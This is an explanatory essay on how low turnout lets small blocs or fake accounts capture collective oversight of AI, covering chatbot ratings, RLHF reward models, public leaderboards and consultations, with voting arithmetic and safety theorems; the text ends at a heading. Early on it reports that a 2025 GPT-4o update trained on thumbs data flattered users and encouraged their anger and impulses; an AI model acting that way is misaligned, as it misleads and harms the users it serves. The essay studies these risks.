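# Low participation and the capture of collective AI oversight

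## What is collective oversight of AI, and who takes part?

Collective oversight is any arrangement that combines the judgements of many people to rate, correct, train or govern an AI system. A company may use it to learn which answers its customers like, and a government may use it to learn what the public thinks of a proposed law on AI. Taking part is usually voluntary, and most eligible people do not. The share who do is the participation rate, or turnout. When turnout is low, there is a risk of capture, in which a small group obtains an outcome that most eligible people would reject.

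Participation per item is the number of honest judgements on one question, note, model or subject. It can be low where it matters even when total participation is high. A chatbot company might collect a million ratings in a month but only a dozen on answers about Finnish inheritance law.

### The main channels

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies are probably the most familiar channel. Anyone who uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can press them. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) points out that people who do not use it have no say, and that users cannot confer with one another or change a rating later. OpenAI pools the clicks and decides whether to use them to compare two versions of a model or to train one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the model GPT-4o that added thumbs data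 as a training signal. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and their impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the launch started. The company believes the thumbs data was one of several changes that together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Companies also pay people to judge answers, mostly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The company picks the raters and writes their guidelines. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Engineers use these choices, called preference data, to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Under the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a predicted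 73% chance of being preferred. The engineers then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the chatbot Meta AI with one reward model based on paid annotators' views of helpfulness and another based on their marks for safety violations. A reward model also scores answers to prompts that no rater saw, so a few judgements on a rare subject may affect many answers.

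Almost anyone can take part in public rankings of AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and ranks them (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). The operators use these comparisons to give each model a score, much as chess federations rate players, and rank the models by score on a public leaderboard.

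The social network X relies on volunteers to correct misleading posts. Contributors whose accounts meet its conditions write short Community Notes and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. X publishes a note only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful, a method known as bridging. Since 2025, X has also let AI programs draft notes, so human raters now decide whether machine-written notes are published too.

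Public consultations are the least structured of these channels. When the British government asked whether AI developers should need a licence to train on copyrighted works, any member of the public could reply online or by email. Around 80 officials and analysts read the replies and picked out themes, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Ministers made the decision, with no formula for combining the replies. A company can also recruit its own panel, as OpenAI did for *Collective alignment* (2025). The panel was not open to everyone who wanted to join. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and then chose to adopt some of the resulting proposals and set others aside.

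### How many chatbot users give feedback

The most carefully measured rate of user feedback comes from a coding assistant inside Google. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a random sample of 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests between 10 March and 11 May 2025. The server logs held about 36,000 turns in roughly 6,300 conversations. The developers had given a thumbs up or down to about 200 turns (0.6%), spread over about 120 conversations (2%), so at most a third of the developers can have rated anything. Logs are better evidence than people's memories of what they clicked, but professional programmers using an internal tool may behave differently from the public.

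Other figures vary with what the researchers counted. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart-emoji "Love" reaction, which is only one kind of positive feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of the users of BlenderBot, a research chatbot, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 2022. Those users had agreed to share their data, so they were already more willing than most to participate. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's study, 76% of respondents said they had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but this is not a participation rate because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback.

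Users who never click a rating button still react in what they write. Nam and colleagues detected positive or negative feeling in the wording of about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of clicks. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, counting rephrased requests and requests for clarification. A missing rating is therefore weak evidence that a user had no opinion.

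A company can also use a signal that is rare. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples in which they raised the share of Love reactions from 0.1% to 10%. They used it to train a reward model, then trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on that model. In a live trial, the version that gave the reward model the most weight drew 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, and the most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Everyone assigned to that version got the new tone, including the great majority who had never sent a Love reaction.

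### Why most people abstain

Some people do not know that they can take part. Of the 78 respondents to Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had not used the feedback features, about 35% said they were unaware of them, which was the most common explanation. Nam and colleagues suspect that developers have too little motivation to interrupt their work. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology research that treats feedback as a trade-off, in which people offer detail only when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort and social awkwardness.

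Political scientists have a compact version of the same idea, the voting calculus. A person votes if

pB + D > C

where p is the chance that one vote decides the outcome, B is what the voter gains if the preferred side wins, D is the value of having done one's duty, and C is the cost in time and trouble. Anthony Downs developed the underlying argument in 1957. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added the duty term in 1968, since without it the theory implies that hardly anyone should vote in a large election.

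Suppose 1,000 other people are voting on a rule for a chatbot, and each has a 55% chance of supporting it. The chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 6,000. A user to whom the result is worth $100 gains less than two cents, on average, by voting. If reading the proposal takes ten minutes that the user values at $3, the user will vote only if doing their duty is worth almost $3 to them. Even if opinion were evenly split, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 40 and the expected gain about $2.50, still less than $3. But at 55% support, an illustrator with $50,000 of licensing income at stake would gain about $8, on average, by voting, which is reason enough to vote without any sense of duty.

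The formula fits a yes-or-no vote better than a rating. A single thumbs-up can at most shift an average slightly, so p becomes the size of that shift. Clicking takes a second, but the user must decide again after each reply whether to click, and seldom sees a result. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 11% of the 152 people who had sent OpenAI written comments had heard back. Their main motive was to "contribute to AI development", which counts toward D in the formula.

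The economist Mancur Olson extended this reasoning to groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When every member of a group receives a benefit whether or not they worked for it, each has a reason to leave the work to others, especially in large groups where each person's share is small. Suppose a rule brings 100 companies $1 million each and costs 10 million users $20 each. The users lose $200 million in total, twice what the companies gain. It still makes sense for a company to spend $100,000 campaigning for the rule, while a user has only $20 to gain from spending a week opposing it. Olson accepted that large groups organise when they can compel members to contribute or reward those who do. Online forums have since made organising much easier, which weakens his prediction for scattered groups whose members care a great deal.

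### Volunteers, blocs and fake participants

Feedback can be unrepresentative without anyone planning it. People who choose to rate answers differ from people who do not, so even honest ratings can mislead. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system from their own earlier filing in which 34% of the ratings were positive, although they estimated that 83% of the answers were satisfactory. A gap this wide can arise when few users rate answers and dissatisfied users do so more often. For example, if 830 of 1,000 replies are good and 170 are bad, and 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied users click, the company receives about 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down. Because the 83% is an estimate from a statistical model, the case is more useful for showing how the bias arises than for measuring how large it usually is.

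Feedback can also skew towards praise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that around three-quarters of the ratings that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave in October and November 2024 were positive, but notes that these users are a self-selected group. Liu and colleagues noticed that some praise in the Chatbot Arena logs came from people who had talked a model into a harmful task and wanted more. A sincere complaint can still reflect one person's taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had an AI model sort written complaints, and it classed 47.9% as applying to every user who asked the same question.

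A bloc is a group of real people who take part together to obtain one outcome. The British copyright consultation shows what one may look like from outside. It drew just over 11,500 responses, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that more than 3,000 of them followed template letters. According to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, 88% of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form wanted licences to be required in all cases. Only 3% supported the government's preferred option, an exception to copyright from which rights holders could opt out. The template letters did not create that majority. Even if 3,000 of them had come through the online form and all had backed licensing, removing them would still leave about 83% in favour. These figures don't show whether the other respondents resembled the public. Even if every response had come from a different British adult, the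 respondents would have been roughly one adult in 5,000.

Fake participants, or Sybils, are accounts or identities that someone else controls. When submissions have identical wording, only an identity check can show whether they came from 3,000 campaigners or one person using 3,000 names. Sybils matter only where influence depends on the number of accounts. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on votes recorded through blockchain software and often have low turnout, usually give one vote per token, so a holder gains nothing by spreading tokens over many accounts. On a website with free registration, however, a person can get a second vote by opening a second account. Identity checks can remove Sybils, but they do not stop real people from acting as a bloc or make honest volunteers more representative.

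### Whether a motivated minority has captured anything

People disagree about how to judge a bloc whose members are all real and entitled to vote. Its defenders argue that it is fair for the people who care most to decide, because everyone had the same chance to take part and persuading allies to turn up is ordinary politics. They also argue that a headcount ignores how much each person has at stake. For example, if a rule gives 100 people $20 each and costs 900 people $1 each, the minority gains $2,000 and the majority loses $900, so the group as a whole is better off if the minority wins.

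Critics answer that abstention is not consent. Under the voting calculus, a person can care about a result and still have good reason to stay at home, and someone who has never heard of a vote has agreed to nothing. If each of the 900 people in the majority lost $5 in the example, their total loss would be $4,500, more than double the minority's gain. Most of them would still not bother to vote, so the count could be 100 to nil in both cases, and no one could tell from the tally which case it was.

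The protests over GPT-4o are a mild example. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then restored access for paying customers within days after users objected. OpenAI (2026) later credited "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying subscribers. By early 2026 only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure measures use months after the protests, not how many people protested. The episode is hard to call capture in any case, because customers who did not want the old model could ignore it.

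Copyright law applies to everyone, so the British case is harder. Oxford Law Faculty's *Oxford IP researchers cited in UK government report on copyright* reports that the government has since dropped the exception. Authors and AI companies both had concentrated interests of the kind Olson described. The much larger public who read books and use chatbots had diffuse interests, and we can learn little about what they wanted by counting volunteers.

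Evidence is missing on what the people who didn't vote think. Researchers could put the same question, with the same background material, to a random sample of them. If the sample agreed with the people who voted, low turnout did not harm the result. If it disagreed, researchers would next need to find out whether the non-voters had known about the vote, how much they stood to lose, and whether they would have voted had it been easier. An experiment can test the last point. When Sharma and colleagues gave 20 people a chatbot interface that made feedback easier to express, the participants gave more and better feedback than with ordinary ChatGPT. A similar change to a public vote would show whether the outcome shifts when voting takes less effort. Even full information would not settle whether a minority should prevail when it gains more than the majority loses. Capture here means an outcome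 that most of those entitled to decide would reject, so it depends on how many people object, not on how much each stands to gain or lose. Someone who thinks a minority with more at stake should prevail can therefore accept that a vote was captured and still consider the result fair.

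## How many votes does a small group need when most people abstain?

Suppose N people may vote on a proposal and a fraction t of them do so honestly, meaning that they vote as they really think and belong to no bloc. A share s of these honest voters oppose the proposal. That makes stN votes against and (1 − s)tN in favour, so the opponents lead by (2s − 1)tN. To pass the proposal by simple majority, a bloc must add A votes, where

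A > (2s − 1)tN

If 60% of a million honest voters oppose what the bloc wants and everyone votes, the opponents lead by 200,000, so the bloc needs just over 200,000 extra votes to win. At 5% turnout, 30,000 people vote against and 20,000 in favour, so it needs just over 10,000. At 1% turnout, it needs just over 2,000. The bloc supplies about one in six of the votes counted in all three cases, but it is much easier to recruit 2,000 people or create 2,000 fake accounts than 200,000.

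The formula adds the bloc's votes to the million, which is appropriate for fake accounts. If the bloc's members are real people from among the million, it needs slightly fewer votes, about 167,000 when everyone else votes and 9,900 when 5% of the others do. Winning over an honest opponent who was going to vote anyway is worth two extra votes, because it adds one to the bloc's side and removes one from the other.

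A close split reduces the number of votes a small bloc needs as much as low turnout does, because the bloc only has to overcome the leading side's margin. The table shows the number of votes the bloc must exceed in an electorate of one million.

| Honest turnout | 60% opposed | 51% opposed | 50.5% opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |

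A bloc needs 10,000 votes to overcome 50.5% opposition at full turnout, the same number it needs to overcome 60% opposition at 5% turnout. High turnout therefore offers little protection when honest voters are almost evenly split.

When opinion is split exactly 50–50, the formula gives a required bloc of zero, but the votes cast rarely tie exactly. If 10,000 honest voters each vote as if by coin toss, one side typically leads by around 100 votes, the square root of 10,000. A bloc of 100 would then win about 84% of the time, and a bloc of 200 about 98%. Xia (2022) proved a related result for elections with three or more options in *The Impact of a Coalition*. When votes are evenly random, the chance that some coalition of B among n voters could change the winner grows in proportion to B/√n, up to a ceiling, under many common voting rules. Quadrupling the number of honest voters would therefore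 only double the coalition needed for the same chance. Xia notes that many researchers consider evenly random votes unrealistic. When opinion leans clearly one way, the lead grows in proportion to turnout, as in the main formula.

### When abstainers differ from voters

The example assumes that abstainers hold the same views as voters. If they don't, a minority can win without an attacker. Suppose 60% of the million oppose a proposal, but only 4% of opponents vote, compared with 6.5% of supporters. The proposal then passes by 26,000 votes to 24,000, although 600,000 people oppose it. Total turnout is still 5%. The formula still works if s is the share of actual voters who are opposed, here 48%, but it gives a negative number because the proposal's backers need no extra votes.

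With this split of opinion, the supporters win whenever their turnout rate is more than one and a half times that of the opponents. If more than two-thirds of the opponents vote, the supporters lose even if all 400,000 of them vote. Low turnout leaves much more room for such a difference in turnout rates, which can also favour the majority. If 6% of the opponents and 3.5% of the supporters vote, total turnout is again 5%, but the opponents lead by 22,000 and a bloc needs more than twice as many votes as before.

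School finance votes in the United States probably contain real examples. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2018), in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, studied more than 10,000 votes on school taxes and bonds in California, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, and used a commercial voter database to see who took part. In presidential elections, people aged 65 and over made up 35% to 39% of voters. In special elections, held on separate dates with turnout below 30%, their share was 8 to 16 percentage points higher. (The database gives ages some years after many of the votes, so it overstates the number of older voters on every date.)

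In California, Ohio and Wisconsin, school proposals were 10 to 18 percentage points less likely to pass in a special election than in a presidential one. In Texas they were 15 points more likely to pass. Texas freezes homeowners' school taxes when they turn 65, so older voters there can support a new school without paying for it. Kogan and colleagues caution that districts choose their own election dates, perhaps for reasons that also affect the result, so the comparison does not prove that older voters made the difference. Still, the opposite result in Texas is what one would expect if they did, since the same shift toward older voters occurred there but their interests were different.

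### When the absent majority responds

The attack itself can also change turnout. In the example with 5% turnout, 570,000 opponents don't vote. Suppose a bloc brings 11,000 extra votes, enough to win by 1,000. If the absent opponents learn of the plan and 1,001 of them vote, fewer than one in 500, the bloc loses. If the bloc doubled to 22,000 votes, about 2% of the absent opponents could still defeat it. To be safe even if every opponent voted, it would need more than 580,000. A bloc that stays hidden until the result is final needs only about 10,000, so secrecy can help it more than extra votes.

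Voting late has a similar effect when the running count is public. If 11,000 unexpected votes arrive on the first day of a week-long vote, opponents have six days to respond, but they have no time if the votes arrive in the last minute. Organisers can remove this advantage by hiding the count until voting closes, but that also hides an early surge, so opponents may not realise in time that they need to vote.

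People who notice an attack have more reason to vote than before, because a bloc can turn a safe majority into a close race, where a single vote is more likely to matter. *Election Timing and Public Policy* (Berry and Gersen, 2011) similarly argues that if elected officials stray too far from public opinion, people who normally abstain may vote against them, and that this threat limits how far officials can favour a small group.

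San Diego County, California, saw both a quiet campaign and a response to it. Robert Simonds, a former minister whose organisation worked to elect conservative Christians to school boards, had written in a 1985 booklet that 100 to 300 voters could elect an entire board if 10,000 people vote, according to *Christian Soldier* (Hill, 1992). By the formula, this is true only in a close race, where at most about 50.5% of the other voters (for a group of 100) or 51.5% (for a group of 300) are opposed.

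In 1990, 24 of the 46 school board candidates on a slate distributed to San Diego churches won seats. Campaigners handed out leaflets in church car parks and found voters through church telephone directories. Ralph Reed, who directed the Christian Coalition, an allied group, said the aim was to reach supporters "in a way that does not attract the fire of our opponents". Critics accused the candidates of avoiding public forums and playing down their views. Robert Simonds, who led Citizens for Excellence in Education, denied that its members had used stealth tactics.

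The victories prompted teachers' unions, religious leaders and local activists to back their own candidates in 1992, and two new groups set out to publicise the conservatives' campaign (Los Angeles Times, *Religious Right, Foes Vie in School Races*, 1992). That November, only 10 of the 30 candidates endorsed by a Christian publication won (Los Angeles Times, *Religious Right Captures Majority on Vista Board*, 1992). Education Week (1992) reported a steeper fall in the share of candidates who won, from about two-thirds in 1990 to one-third in 1992, but the figures came from an advocacy group that had campaigned against the conservatives, and the 1990 figure covered many kinds of public office. The 1992 vote also coincided with a presidential election, which raises turnout by itself, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the publicity.

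The conservatives won a majority on the school board in the town of Vista despite organised opposition. That opposition also came two years after the first victories. The delay was tolerable because voters could replace board members at a later election. It would have done far more harm if the 1990 vote had approved a payment that nobody could recover.

Absent voters can protect a decision only if they hear of the threat while they can still vote and have enough at stake to act. Someone who stands to lose only a few cents may reasonably ignore even a well-publicised attack. Absent voters are also a poor defence against a person who can create fake accounts faster than real people turn up to vote.

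### Evidence from off-cycle elections

American local elections offer a test of this arithmetic because similar contests have very different levels of turnout. On-cycle elections share a date with national or statewide elections, and off-cycle elections do not. Anzia (2011) argued in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* that off-cycle dates favour organised groups, because their members vote whatever the date and the supporters they bring out have more effect when few others vote. An extra 500 votes can overturn a lead of almost 5 percentage points when 10,000 people vote, but only just over 1 point when 40,000 do. Anzia quotes a Michigan school board member who estimated that teachers could bring out 1,600 of the 3,000 voters in a June election, enough to win even if the other 1,400 all opposed them. In a November election with 16,000 voters, those 1,600 would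 be only a tenth of the total.

Anzia tested the theory on teachers' pay, because teachers' unions are usually the strongest group in school board elections and the boards largely set salaries. The study covered 672 districts in eight states that had both on-cycle and off-cycle school board elections. It compared districts within the same state, allowing for size, family income and other differences. Off-cycle districts paid new teachers 1.5% more, teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience 3.8% more, and teachers at the top of the scale 4.2% more. For the middle group, the difference ranged from $1,375 a year in Tennessee to $2,072 in California.

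In Minnesota, Anzia could measure turnout directly. The median off-cycle school election in 2007 drew 13% of registered voters, 23 percentage points below the median on-cycle election a year earlier. A fall in turnout from 10% to 5% went with 0.7% higher pay, while a fall from 30% to 25% went with only 0.3%. This fits the formula, since the first fall halves the votes a bloc needs and the second cuts them by a sixth. District superintendents, whose pay unions have little reason to raise, earned no more in off-cycle districts, which is evidence that off-cycle voters don't simply favour higher spending on schools.

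However, a strong union might win both higher pay and an off-cycle election date, which weakens the comparison. Anzia allowed for union membership but called the measure crude. To address the problem, Berry and Gersen followed California districts over time. A 1986 law let districts move their elections from odd years, when turnout was typically 13%, to even years, when it was typically 33%. Between 1999 and 2008, districts that had moved paid experienced teachers about $2,600 less than districts that had not. But they had already paid about $2,000 less in 1987, when every district still voted off-cycle. Election timing could therefore explain only about $600, or 1% of pay, and even that difference disappeared in some versions of the analysis. California's state government largely fixes each district's budget, so unions there may have had less to gain than unions elsewhere.

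Texas provides a cleaner test, because a 2006 law forced some school districts to move their elections on-cycle. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw (2024), in *The Electoral and Policy Effects of Election Timing*, report Anzia's finding that those districts then gave teachers raises about 1% lower. They put the effect across the school studies at 0 to 3 percentage points of pay. They also examined nearly 28,000 city and county elections. Average turnout in mayoral elections was 29% on-cycle and 13.3% off-cycle, yet changing the date had no detectable effect on public spending, average staff pay or the ideology of the winners. Their estimate for city pay was precise enough to make a fall of much more than 1% unlikely. An average across all staff could still hide a gain for one well-organised group. Anzia's dissertation, *Election timing and the political influence of the organized*, reports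 such a gain for firefighters in California cities.

The effects may be small partly because the blocs are small even when turnout is low. Kogan and colleagues found that school employees rarely made up more than 10% of voters in special elections, and only about 3% in California. These figures include retired teachers and people who work in other districts, but leave out spouses and other allies whom a union might bring to the polls. By the formula, a bloc that supplies 3% of all votes can reverse a result only when the other voters oppose it by a margin of less than 3% of the total. At least three-quarters of the school finance votes had margins above 3 percentage points. But Kogan and colleagues also cite a close race, a 1997 school board election in Charter Oak, California, in which the margin was 89 votes and 108 district employees voted.

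Most residents might approve of higher pay, so it does not prove capture. *Off-Cycle and Out of Sync* (Hartney and Hayes, 2021) addresses the question more directly by comparing school boards with their residents' political preferences. It found a poorer match in off-cycle districts, although de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw describe the effect as modest.

Schueler and Houston (2026), in *Public Opinion on Electoral Policy*, surveyed 8,625 people and found that teachers supported on-cycle elections more strongly than the general public did. Most teachers still supported them after reading that the change might weaken their unions. This is evidence of what teachers want, but it doesn't show whether unions benefit from off-cycle elections. The public also knew little about when school board elections take place, so some people who could outvote a bloc may not know that there is an election.

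### Participation per item

In these elections, each voter's ballot includes every local question. Some people leave questions blank, so Kogan and colleagues measured turnout by counting the yes and no votes on each proposal. Still, if 10,000 people vote, most questions will probably receive several thousand votes. Moving a local election on-cycle raises participation on local questions because people who came to choose a president can answer them with almost no extra effort.

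Ratings of AI systems work differently, because each person rates only a few outputs. Suppose a million people each rate one chatbot answer, and their ratings fall evenly across 100,000 subjects. Everyone has taken part, but each subject has only 10 ratings. If 6 people dislike the answers on one subject and 4 like them, a bloc needs just 3 extra favourable ratings to reverse the majority. Applying the formula to all million ratings, with the same 60% opposed, would give a figure of more than 200,000.

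With so few ratings, results are unreliable even when everyone rates honestly. If 60% of all users dislike the answers and a random 10 of them submit ratings, the minority view wins outright about one time in six, and the ratings tie about one time in five. A bloc's three extra ratings would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Other users are less likely to respond in the way that can defeat a bloc in a public election, because few of them would notice a change in the ratings on Finnish inheritance law.

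In practice, ratings would cluster on popular subjects, making the others easier for a small group to capture. If 1,000 popular subjects drew 900,000 of the million ratings, the other 99,000 would have about one rating each, and a bloc could outvote a single honest critic with two ratings. If the number of users doubled and their interests were spread the same way, those subjects would average about two ratings each, and a bloc would need three to outvote two honest critics.

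## Can any voting rule be safe when most people abstain?

Under simple majority rule, a bloc only has to overcome the lead among the people who vote, which may be a handful of votes. Organisers can raise the number of votes a bloc needs by requiring more support for changing things than for leaving them as they are. If changes needed 90% support, few small blocs could pass one, but a small bloc could also veto changes that nearly everyone wants.

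Theorists judge a voting rule by two properties, safety and liveness. A rule is safe if fake votes and abstention cannot move the outcome away from the status quo against the will of the majority of honest people, including those who abstain. It is live if the honest people who do vote can still change the status quo, no matter how the fake voters vote. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a rule that rejects every proposal is safe and a rule that accepts any proposal with a single supporter is live.

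### When every honest person votes

The simplest case has Sybils (fake accounts) but no abstention. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, showed that a proposal should then need a simple majority plus half the Sybils' share of the electorate. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are fake, the proposal needs more than 55%, which means at least 551 votes. Even if all 100 fakes vote in favour, those votes must include at least 451 of the 900 honest people, which is a majority. A lower threshold would be unsafe, because 550 votes could come from 100 fakes and exactly half of the honest people.

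The fakes can also vote against a proposal, in which case 551 of the 900 honest people, just over 61%, must support it for it to pass. The required share rises with the number of fakes. Once fakes make up a third of the electorate, they can block any proposal, even one that every honest voter supports, though they still cannot force a change.

This result depends on having a status quo to fall back on. Shahaf and his co-authors contrast it with earlier work by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Makoto Yokoo on votes with no default option. In such votes, the only rule that gives nobody a reason to create fake accounts chooses an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise picks a winner at random. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) makes the status quo an option in every vote. The earlier finding no longer applies because voters can keep the status quo when the result is doubtful.

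Supermajorities are useful even when there are no Sybils. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes them as a protection against accidental majorities. They can also stop a group from replacing A with B, then B with C, then C with A, when nobody has changed their mind.

### Adding votes for the status quo

Shahaf and colleagues acknowledged that Sybils have an obvious reason to vote and that honest people may have much less. Reshef Meir joined the same three researchers to add abstention to the theory in *Safe Voting*, first titled *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*. They describe the threat with two numbers, both shares of the whole population, fakes included:

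- σ (sigma) is the share who are Sybils.
- μ (mu) is the share who are honest people who abstain.

The remaining 1 − σ − μ are honest people who vote. The theory assumes that every Sybil votes.

Suppose there are five voters, two Sybils and three honest people. One honest person votes for a proposal. The other two oppose it, but only one of them votes. Both Sybils vote for the proposal, so it passes by 3 votes to 1 even though most of the honest people oppose it. If the organiser adds two virtual votes for the status quo, which belong to nobody, the count becomes 3–3, and a tie leaves the status quo in place.

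In a larger population, the organiser needs a number of virtual votes equal to the Sybils plus the honest abstainers, a share σ + μ of the population. Take 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake and 200 belong to honest people who abstain. If the 900 honest people divide equally, there is no majority for change. In the worst case, though, all 450 supporters vote and all 200 abstainers are opponents. With the fakes, the proposal gets 550 votes to 250, a lead of 300. Each Sybil has added one vote to that lead and each absent opponent has failed to subtract one, so 300 virtual votes cancel it exactly. (For the five voters this calculation gives three virtual votes. Two are enough because three people cannot divide equally.)

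Adding virtual votes has the same effect as requiring a supermajority. In the example, 800 accounts vote, and a proposal must beat the votes against it plus 300. It therefore needs more than 550 of the 800, or 68.75%. In general, its share of the votes cast must exceed

1/2 + (σ + μ) / (2(1 − μ))

If nobody abstains, this is the same as the earlier rule of a majority plus half the Sybils' share. As abstention grows, the threshold rises, because the organiser has to allow for more absent opponents while counting fewer votes.

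### The limit on fakes and abstention

At some point the threshold becomes so high that the honest people who vote cannot reach it. The main theorem of *Safe Voting* gives the limit. A rule can be fully safe and live only if

3σ + 2μ < 1

The virtual votes show why a rule exists below this limit. For liveness, the honest voters must be able to outnumber the Sybils and the virtual votes together, so 1 − σ − μ must exceed σ + (σ + μ), which rearranges to the condition 3σ + 2μ < 1.

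The harder part is to show that no cleverer rule could do better. Imagine a population of 1,000 with 100 Sybils and 400 honest abstainers, and a vote of 500 to 100 in favour of a proposal. Two quite different situations could produce that count:

- All 500 honest voters support the proposal and the 100 Sybils oppose it.
- The 500 votes in favour come from 400 honest people and 100 Sybils, the 100 votes against come from honest people, and all 400 abstainers are also opposed.

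In the first situation the proposal must pass, or the honest voters could never change anything. In the second it must fail, because honest people oppose it by 500 to 400. A rule based only on the count must give the same result in both situations, so it cannot be both safe and live. With general shares, honest supporters in the second situation make up 1 − 2σ − μ and honest opponents σ + μ. The two requirements conflict unless these supporters outnumber the opponents, which again means 3σ + 2μ < 1.

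If 10% of the population are Sybils, abstention must stay below 35%. At 50% abstention, no rule works even without Sybils. Suppose 500 of 1,000 honest people vote, all in favour of a change. The organiser cannot rule out that the other 500 all oppose it, which would mean there is no majority for the change.

Even below the limit, liveness may require near-agreement among honest voters. With 100 Sybils, 200 abstainers and 300 virtual votes, a proposal that the Sybils oppose needs the support of 551 of the 700 honest voters, or about 79%.

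Many real votes fall outside the limit. Turnout in Swiss federal votes averaged 47% between 2011 and 2024, according to *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026). *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* (Meir, 2025) gives typical turnout of 1% to 14% for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Public channels for rating AI systems are unlikely to get higher participation, since users of Google's coding assistant rated only 0.6% of its turns.

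However, a vote outside the limit can still give the right result. Meir cites the political scientists Arndt Leininger and Lea Heyne, who studied 20 years of Swiss referendums and concluded that higher turnout would probably not have changed the outcomes. He also cites an estimate that full participation would reverse just over 3% of decisions in American company votes, where turnout is about 73%. The theorem is about guarantees, so it has to cover the rare vote in which almost all the abstainers are on one side.

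It also has to cover every possible division of opinion, because the organiser doesn't know the margin before the vote.

### If people abstain at random

*Safe Voting* also gives a milder limit for honest people who abstain at random, so that those who vote hold the same mix of opinions as those who don't. Absent opponents are then matched by absent supporters. If honest opinion is equally divided, the honest votes cancel out and the Sybils supply the whole lead, so the organiser needs only σ virtual votes instead of σ + μ. The honest voters must be able to outnumber the Sybils and those virtual votes, which means that 1 − σ − μ must exceed 2σ, or

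3σ + μ < 1

Voters, fake and honest together, make up a share 1 − μ of the population, so the condition means that Sybils must be fewer than a third of voters. The same one-third limit applies when nobody abstains, but it is then a third of the whole population.

| Honest abstainers | Sybil limit, worst case | Sybil limit, random abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 26.7% |
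| 35% | 10% | 21.7% |
| 50% | no safe and live rule | 16.7% |
| 80% | no safe and live rule | 6.7% |
| 95% | no safe and live rule | 1.7% |

When 95% of the whole population abstains, fake accounts (Sybils) must make up less than 1.7% of that population for the safety guarantee to hold. In a population of a million, 50,000 accounts would vote, and about 16,700 fakes among them would be enough to break the guarantee. Creating that many would be hard if each account needed a passport check, but easy if anybody could register with an email address.

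The milder limit also needs enough honest votes for chance to average out, and a subject with only ten ratings does not have them.

The evidence suggests that people don't abstain at random. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* notes that abstainers differ systematically from voters, and that education is among the most consistent predictors of turnout. Voters in American school finance elections also tend to be older than abstainers. These differences matter only when voters and abstainers hold different opinions on the question, which may be why the Swiss results look sound and the school results less so.

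Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, use a similar assumption to decide when a vote can end early. They treat the votes received so far as a sample of what everyone wants and calculate how large a lead is convincing. By their approximation, if 100 of 1,000 people have voted and the count is 61 to 39, there is only about a 1% chance that most of the 1,000 are on the other side. In the worst case, where the 900 who haven't voted could hold any views, the same count would not show what the majority wants. Their model does not include Sybils.

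Bhatt and colleagues tested the method on past referendums of Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on spending and software changes. With a 2% error tolerance, it would have settled the median referendum on about day 11 of a 28-day period. Its decisions differed from the final majority of accounts in 1.7% of cases. To get the error that low, they had to make the threshold stricter than it would need to be if people voted at random times, because the early voters were not representative.

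The test also leaves out people who never vote. The researchers set the electorate at 496 accounts, the highest turnout in the first half of their data, and checked early results against later ones. A close match shows that early voters resembled late voters, but voters as a group could still differ from the token holders who never voted. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that people may respond to the rule. The lead it requires falls to zero by the deadline, so a minority too small to win early could wait and then close the vote in its own favour.

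### Voting through proxies

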